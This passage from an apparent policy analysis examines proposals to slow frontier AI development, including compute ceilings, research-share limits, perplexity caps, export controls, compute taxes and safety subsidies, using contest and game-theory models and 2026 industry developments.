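A ceiling forbids training with more than a set amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers AI far smarter than people likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. By 2025, developers had trained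 about 30 models with more than ten times the compute the treaty would allow.

A ceiling on each model's training compute doesn't limit how many models a lab trains, just as the Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. The ceiling also doesn't limit how efficiently a lab uses its compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling two years from now would match one trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

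However, algorithms may not improve as fast when compute is limited. In the same paper's model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. The slowdown would be smaller if algorithms kept improving regardless of compute. In the model, compute and algorithms are therefore more like two required inputs than perfect substitutes. Scher and colleagues don't rely on limited compute to slow algorithmic progress. Their treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, and a technical body could lower the compute ceiling as methods improve.

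A share limit caps the fraction of a lab's compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap, with independent auditors checking each company's figures. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent disaster and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable policy.

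The same group had earlier suggested minimums instead, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). For example, a lab would reserve 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety work that it must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another option would let labs automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

A low ceiling holds unequal labs to the same size of model, whereas a share limit preserves the leader's advantage, as a uniform tax does. If one lab has four times as much compute as another, a 15% share still gives it four times as much for research. Che and Gale's result depends on ties, which only the ceiling produces.

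A share limit is also soft, because a lab can do more research by buying more chips. Under a 15% limit, a lab has to use 5.67 units of compute on other work for each unit it uses on research. If the other work earns back 90% of its cost, the shortfall amounts to a 57% tax on research compute. If it earns back its full cost, there is no tax. In the short run, a lab can't get many more chips, so the limit does cut its research. Over several years, the limit could lead labs to buy more chips than they otherwise would.

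### An accord without a speed limit

The best-known agreement so far contains none of these limits. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Its text mentions that these steps could be made law, but each company would still choose its own speed.

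On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared ceilings on AI development based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). He did not say where the first ceiling should be or when it should start (凤凰网, *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议*, 2026).

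On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own post. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its two principles. The first is that labs should agree on how far AI may surpass people and loosen that limit as safety methods improve. The second is that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This post did not give a number for the limit either.

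A limit on perplexity would cap results instead of effort. The advantage is that a lab with a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner but could not pass it. However, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). Labs would also still have a reason to race to the limit, because the first to reach it could sign up customers before its rivals caught up.

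### Could a ceiling make labs spend more?

For frontier labs, the effort in the cap theory is compute and the prize is commercial leadership. Two labs tie when both reach the compute cap and offer equally good models.

There are only a few frontier labs, so the theorem that caps always lower spending in very large contests gives little reason to expect that result here. But most of the other conditions under which a cap would raise spending look doubtful. The lab that spends most isn't certain to win, because a rival may find a better algorithm and customers can switch. That could change if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes decisive. Labs also don't know exactly how strong their rivals are, since a company may have better models in-house than the ones it sells.

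Ties probably favour the leader, because most customers have little reason to leave the lab they already use if two models are equally good. When the strong side wins ties in the all-pay auction with values of 8 and 2, a cap of 0.9 reduces total effort instead of raising it.

The level of the cap also matters. MIRI's ceiling is less than a tenth of the compute used to train many existing models. In the same auction, a cap at a tenth of the highest effort, or 0.2, would reduce total effort from 1.25 to 0.4. A ceiling just below the compute needed for the next planned training run would be more likely to backfire.

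A very low ceiling makes the frontier cheap to reach, which can attract more contestants. Seven contestants spending 0.2 each would together spend 1.4, more than the original two spent without a cap. The extra five would enter only if each valued the prize at more than 1.4, and their entry would be less likely under a treaty that requires permission for every large training run.

A compute ceiling seems unlikely to raise labs' total spending through Che and Gale's mechanism. But it could reduce spending much less than expected if labs put the money into many smaller training runs, better data or better algorithms.

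### The United States and China

The United States and China come closer to the theory's conditions, because they are the only two main rivals and the United States has been ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Nobody knows whether a small lead in AI would bring a decisive military or economic advantage, but a government that believes it would may spend as though it were in an all-pay auction.

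Two labs with equal models have to split the customers, but two countries with equal AI may each feel nearly as safe as if they led. Suppose a tie is worth 90% of the prize to each side, or 7.2 and 1.8 for the usual pair. Under a cap of 0.9, both still spend 0.9, and total effort rises from 1.25 to 1.8. But their combined gain rises from 6 to 7.2, instead of falling to 3.2 as it does when a coin toss decides the tie.

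The temptation to cheat also shrinks. If the strong side secretly spent a little more than 0.9, it would gain 0.8, compared with 4 if ties were decided by a coin toss. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when each government mainly fears falling behind than when each wants to dominate.

A cap is much less attractive to a country if its rival is not capped too. In the all-pay auction, if only the strong side accepts a cap of 0.9, the weak side can win by spending slightly more than 0.9. The strong side's chance of winning falls from 87.5% to 2.5%, the same drop as when the weak side wins every tie. The loss is smaller in the lottery, where a cap of 0.72 on the strong side alone lowers its chance from 80% to 60%. A cap of 0.72 on both sides would have the same effect, because the weak side spends only 0.48 anyway.

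Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. In the contest model, the strong side's effort would then also help its rival, which none of the examples above allow for. The argument seems strongest while China is behind, because a Chinese lab that had caught up would have much less to copy.

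### When a compute limit is rigid

If verification worked, MIRI's proposed ceiling would be close to a rigid cap, which members could not exceed by spending more. Each member state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into a monitored facility. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP.

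Violations could bring sanctions, the loss of chips and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack. Even a small violation could bring a large penalty, so these penalties should deter much like the large fixed fine discussed earlier, provided governments expect others to carry them out. A state could still exceed the cap by withdrawing from the treaty, which requires 12 months' notice, but during that year the others may act to make sure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

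A regulator who mainly wants labs to waste less money may prefer a soft cap, which fines labs for exceeding the limit, because monetary fines don't raise total effort when rivals have equal costs and the judge is impartial. But the lab that values the prize most can pay the fine and go ahead, so a regulator who fears that a single very large training run could cause a catastrophe needs a rigid cap.

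### A race and a common rule in Gan's model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how much a share limit could achieve if the main concern is catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses the share of its compute that goes into capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

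The race for a commercial prize works like a lottery in which finishing earlier raises a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all of them.

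Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up with time. In the model, each extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes four from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues: three companies, an 18-month race, a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a fall in that probability to about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, and then sets the value of a head start at the level that makes this split an equilibrium. Only the table rows below the first are therefore results of the model, and they are scenario calculations, not forecasts.

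| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race (assumed) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

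The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint profits. Gan compares this rule with racing by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. The labs as a group lose 0.25% of their expected value for each month they wait, so a month's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger, added up over the whole period) by more than 0.0025.

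A racing lab demands far more. It bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the figure to 0.75%. By waiting, it also gives its rivals a better chance of the prize. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of what is at stake, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

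The contest accounts for 7.5 of those 8.25 points. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the common rule's 6%. The contest's share is smaller if each lab first has to count all of the danger it creates. That change alone would lower the probability to 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it by only the remaining 27 percentage points. Averaging the results from both orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

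The formula also allows a rough comparison with Larsen and Dean's proposal. A 15% cap on all three labs would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to about 25, a delay of about seven months compared with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The probability of catastrophe would be somewhere between 53% and 66%, judging by Gan's results for nearby shares. The two estimates cover different policies, since Larsen and Dean's company starts from 64% and their cap might take effect before the takeoff period begins. But both suggest that a 15% cap would cause a modest delay.

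Research falls by much more than the speed of progress because compute keeps growing. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it grows about 2,900-fold over the 69 months of the common rule. Such growth is hard to believe if labs have almost stopped developing better models, because much of the money for chips comes from investors who expect those models. If compute grew more slowly, reaching the end of the takeoff period with such a small research share would take much longer than 69 months.

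The results are also sensitive to how much a head start is worth, which nobody has measured. If it were worth half as much as assumed, racing labs would spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were worth twice as much, those figures would be 95% and 81%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but the contest would explain less than half of the gap on average.

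The 0.06% share is optimal only for the labs' profits as Gan defines them. Those profits exclude customer revenue during the takeoff period, the public's loss from waiting almost six years for better AI, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs, all of which a government would have to weigh.

### When only one lab slows down

Some labs have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September 2026, after a series of safety incidents. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial". Amodei also wants Congress to set rules for the whole industry.

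Gan's model suggests why a lab might prefer a rule that applies to every lab. If Anthropic's six-week delay carried through to the end of the takeoff period and its two rivals did not react, its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%, which may be a tolerable loss. But a lab that cut its research to the common rule's 0.06% while its rivals kept racing would have a chance of only about 1%.

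The public would also get much less from one lab's restraint than from a common rule.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe, one lab slows | Probability of catastrophe, all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

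Each lab contributes a third of the danger, so one lab can remove at most that third unless its rivals slow down too. If the two rivals kept their research share at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 61%. In the model, they cut their share to 35%, which lowers the probability to 57%. They slow a little because, with one competitor gone, each already has about an even chance of winning the prize and gains slightly less from extra speed.

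A voluntary pledge by all three labs would bring the full benefit if everyone kept it, but any lab could gain by secretly speeding up. Gan therefore concludes that such a pledge would not hold.

That conclusion assumes that labs choose one research share and never change it, so no lab can respond to a rival that breaks its word. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. The firms can race or "pace" by keeping level with safety research.

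For example, suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and 2% if both pace, and each firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. Pacing is then worth 12.5 years of current profits to each firm. Racing is worth more than that only if the risk of disaster is below 2% a year. If the risk is 5% a year, racing is worth only 9.1 years of current profits.

Firms may agree that pacing is better and still race, because each firm, deciding alone, also considers what it could take from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race. When the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing but not unrestrained racing. At intermediate risk, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In that case, a public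 commitment might help even without penalties, by changing those expectations.

Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm that conceals a new model for several months can build a lead before its rival responds. Regular disclosure of how labs use their compute, as Larsen and Dean propose, could therefore slow the race even before anyone agrees on a cap. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, where each side's progress is probably harder for the other to see.

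## How AI developers respond when compute is scarce

No government has yet put a binding cap on training compute, so nobody has seen how labs behave under one. The closest test is the export rules on advanced chips that the United States introduced in 2022 and has since tightened to slow China's AI development. The rules restrict only one side, but they show what developers try when they can't get enough chips.

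### DeepSeek's efficiency methods

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) present the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a case study, saying that three methods helped it match leading models at a fraction of the cost.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 at a time, it does a sixteenth of the arithmetic needed to run them all, but the model can still draw on what all 64 have learned.

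DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the numbers a model stores as it writes. The model keeps these numbers for every earlier word so that it can refer back to them, and in a long text they fill much of a chip's memory.

Sparse attention reduces the computation a model needs to process long texts. An ordinary model compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. A model with sparse attention first makes a quick pass to pick out the earlier words most likely to matter, then makes the full comparison only with those.

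Mixture-of-experts directly cuts the cost of training. The other two methods mostly make a finished model cheaper to run. They also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model generates a lot of text during this later stage of training, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

According to Bornstein and Bedi, the export rules arguably pushed Chinese developers towards such methods. The size of this effect is hard to judge because companies with plenty of chips also want to save money. Google, for example, has cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30. Large companies adopt published methods and use them at a larger scale, so a method like DeepSeek's may not close the gap between rivals for long. Under a cap on everyone, however, it would let every lab do more within the limit.

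### Domestic chips and American compute

Chinese developers have also turned to domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, which runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used sales figures to work out which chips it holds. The paper estimated the site's computing power as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

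Huawei's total sales are small by the same standard. Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together, they would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips do much less computing per gigabyte. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand in China already exceeds supply and that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI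 chips worldwide.

Weak software is another obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer to train on Western chips whenever they can get them. Some now train on Chinese chips, though. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

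China has abundant electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its new power plants could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Chinese developers have also relied on American compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three sources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside the country, and the outputs of the best American models. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. In November 2026, the US government and the American labs moved to block all three.

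### Two gaps that measure different things

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Horinger is to Colossus 2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

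The figures don't show that a developer with 7% of the compute ends up only three months behind, because the 7% compares two building sites and the three months compares two models. Moonshot may have trained Kimi elsewhere, on chips it bought years ago or rented abroad, and it may have learned from American models. SpaceX owns the largest American data centre, but Anthropic made the leading model in Raschka's comparison.

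A rough calculation suggests that the 7% compute figure and the three-month lag are hard to reconcile. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.5 a year, as estimated in the previous section, a developer with 7% of its rival's training compute would need about two years of progress to match the rival's model. A three-month lag therefore suggests that the real difference in training compute was much smaller than 14 to one, or that other inputs made up for most of it.

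*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. This puts China's capacity at over 40% of America's, but the figures include data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt of Huawei chips does less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia's.

The three-month figure is uncertain too. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Chips are not the only cause of the lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, although no export rule kept Amazon from buying chips.

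### Algorithms and data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. If that pace continued under a cap that cut training compute to a tenth, better methods would make up the loss in about 27 months, with a plausible range of about 7 months to 6 years.

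Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more direct test on small models. They trained models using combinations of each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year.

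The table shows how long each rate of progress would take to offset a tenfold cut in training compute, assuming the cap itself did not slow progress.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fast end | 64-fold | 7 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
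| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, slow end | 1.5-fold | 6.1 years |

A cap might well slow progress, because some research needs large amounts of compute. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and much of the research has gone into fixing these problems. Under a cap, researchers could not encounter the problems that appear at larger scales, and they would have little use for the solutions.

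Work on data is different because a researcher can train small models on different datasets and see which does best. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI systems could automate much of this. They also think careful data selection helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from almost everything. A low compute ceiling would therefore do little to limit one of the best substitutes for compute. However, Patel and Han's own models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's proposed ceiling, so applying their results near that ceiling requires a large extrapolation.

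### Compute used after pretraining

Labs can also move compute from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of prediction errors, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

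Moonshot similarly gained ground on the frontier without training a new base model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

How much this weakens a cap depends on what the cap counts. A limit on all training compute would include reinforcement learning, and MIRI's draft treaty limits it separately. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit on pretraining loss would not cover it. No training limit covers the compute a finished model uses to reason at length about a question.

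Progress in pretraining has recently sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The models' loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

That could mean algorithms are improving much faster than the table assumes, but there are less dramatic explanations. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with spare compute available. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the jump is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. Broader capability indices don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*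 (2026).

If gw is right, the episode points to a risk of temporary caps. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap was in force, and labs could apply them all in one large training run once it ended.

### How soon substitution would undo a cap

The argument that a cap would soon stop working rests on the short lag between Chinese and American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag of open-weight models at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and about 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Reinforcement learning and better data, neither of which needs a record-breaking pretraining run, helped shrink the lag while the export rules were in force.

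However, efficiency methods seem to replace compute only in part. Chinese developers have gone to great lengths to get more compute, including smuggling and renting abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if they had a good substitute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028, and expects that they would help Chinese labs close the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

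The second case seems stronger for a sudden cap, and the first for a cap that stays at the same level for many years. The middle rows of the table suggest that a tenfold cut would delay abilities by roughly two to four years. A longer delay would require the other measures in MIRI's draft treaty, which are a falling ceiling and limits on research.

### When only one side is capped

The export rules may make substitution look easier than it would be under a cap on everyone, because Chinese labs could learn from American models that took far more compute to build. Lifland and colleagues argued that Chinese labs would have less to learn from if American labs slowed down too.

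Substitution might be easier under a shared cap in two other ways. First, American labs would have the same reason to save compute as Chinese labs do now, and they have more chips to experiment with. Second, a ceiling on each training run would leave those chips free for thousands of smaller experiments, whereas a chip shortage restricts both experiments and large runs.

The export rules are an even poorer guide to total spending. Suppose that, in the lottery contest with values of 8 and 2, only the weak side is capped, at 0.16, which is half its usual effort. The strong side then cuts its effort from 1.28 to 0.97. Total effort falls from 1.60 to 1.13, but the same cap on both sides would lower it to 0.32. A shortage of foreign chips also doesn't make a country stop spending. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site cost $6.4 billion.

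The restrictions of November 2026 may provide better evidence. If they hold and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, efficiency and domestic chips must be good substitutes for American compute. If their lag grows, Chinese labs had probably been relying heavily on smuggled and rented chips and on distillation, unless American labs have sped up.

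## Taxes on AI spending and subsidies for safety

A tax on compute would raise its price for every developer who pays the tax, whereas export rules restrict supply only for some. In the basic contest models, a uniform tax lowers effort without changing who wins or how much the rivals pay in total, including the tax. AI is a more complicated case because labs use the same chips to make models stronger and to make them safer, so a compute tax could slow the race and still leave AI more dangerous.

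### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a lab uses *x* units for performance and *y* for safety, its performance is *p* = *Bx*ᵝ, and its chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. The odds that it does not cause a disaster are

*s* = *Ay*ᵅ/*p*ᶿ.

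If a disaster happens at any lab, every lab loses the prize. *A* and *B* measure how productive safety and performance research are. Adding 1% to a lab's safety compute improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by about α%, and adding 1% to its performance compute raises performance by about β%. Each 1% rise in performance lowers those odds by about θ%, because a stronger system is harder to make safe.

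Suppose a higher price leads identical labs to cut both uses of compute by 1%. The lost safety research lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by α%, but the weaker systems raise them by θβ%. Safety therefore improves only if θ > α/β. Labs also change how they divide compute between the two uses, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a higher price makes disaster less likely.

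For example, let α and β both be one half, so that θ has to exceed 1. Suppose two identical labs each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the overall risk 19%, and they lose only the prize if a disaster happens. The table shows the results of the model's equations when the price of compute quadruples.

| After the price quadruples | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for performance, as a share of the old level | 23% | 28% |
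| Compute for safety, as a share of the old level | 29% | 22% |
| Probability of disaster (19% before) | 23% | 16% |

When θ is 1.5, the labs cut safety research by more than performance research, but the risk still falls. Their total spending changes by less than 6% in either case.

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. It could be low, or even negative, for products such as self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe. It seems more likely to be high for systems that might escape human control. But a positive θ is not enough for a compute tax to improve safety, and a regulator who guessed wrong would make a disaster more likely.

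### Cheaper compute for one lab

A government or a cloud provider could also offer one lab a discount on compute. In the same model, a large enough discount makes disaster almost impossible, provided that a lab loses more than the prize if a disaster happens. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can use its cheap compute for safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If a stronger model were worth more even without rivals, the favoured lab would still have a reason to keep making its model stronger.

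Unless θ is low, a modest discount makes disaster more likely at first, because the favoured lab builds a stronger system while its rivals are still competing.

Jensen and colleagues then ask which lab should get half-price compute if one is better at turning compute into performance. When θ is fairly high, the better lab should get the discount, because its larger lead leaves it under less pressure to cut corners. When θ is higher still, neither lab should get one. When θ is low and either lab could cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab is better than helping the stronger one, because the weaker lab would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

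Subsidising the more cautious lab does not reliably improve safety either. It helps if only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the rival lab thinks safety is trivially easy. But if the labs differ in how bad they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. A lead relieves that lab of pressure to cut corners, and its cautious rival won't give up much safety to catch up. These findings come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values, because its equations are too complicated for a general proof.

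A tax or subsidy could instead depend on how a lab behaves. Han and co-authors (2021), whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, compared taxing unsafe development with subsidising safe development. Both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only the tax can suppress worthwhile innovation. Either policy requires a regulator who can tell safe from unsafe development before anything goes wrong.

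### Requiring more safety research

A regulator could require labs to do more safety research instead of using taxes or subsidies. Gan tests this in the model of three racing labs by raising the share of compute that every lab must spend on safety.

| Required safety share | Research share of racing labs | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability of catastrophe, common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
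| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster. Gan's figures imply that a 25% safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept their capability research at 50%. Because they increase it, roughly a quarter of that reduction in risk is lost.

At that safety share, the labs put all their remaining compute into research and serve no customers. They can do so because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real labs need the revenue and would probably speed up less. But even if they didn't speed up at all, the risk would be far higher than under a common rule on research.

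### What the current proposals tax

American politicians have proposed many taxes on AI, but few are meant to address racing. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by what they tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys federal and state plans, and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the main bills in Congress. The table gives examples.

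| What the tax falls on | Example | Main purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or AI revenue | House bill of August 2026 | Pay for public jobs | Osmonbekov |
| Data-centre electricity | Virginia's tax, apparently the first in the country | Respond to data centres' effects on communities | Faivre and Cen |
| Data centres | Senator Wyden's excise tax | Partly to help displaced workers | Osmonbekov |
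| Chips | Equipment taxes, tariffs or export fees | Varies | Ramzanali |
| Company stock | Senator Sanders's one-time 50% tax | Give the public a share of AI companies | Osmonbekov |
| Profits | Windfall profits tax | Varies | Ramzanali |

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would tax large AI companies on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment increases beyond that. The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar. Casar, the bill's main sponsor, wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job losses and fund a jobs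 programme.

A 3% tax on revenue would do little to slow a race. If the whole prize were taxable revenue, the tax would shrink it by 3% for everyone, and total effort in the lottery with values of 8 and 2 would fall from 1.60 to 1.55. The bill's rate could become significant if AI caused mass unemployment, but by then much of the race might be over.

A tax on tokens could even push compute towards research, because it would make serving customers less profitable but wouldn't apply to training runs, which sell no tokens. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) regard this as an advantage. They would tax only final users, to avoid discouraging investment in AI development.

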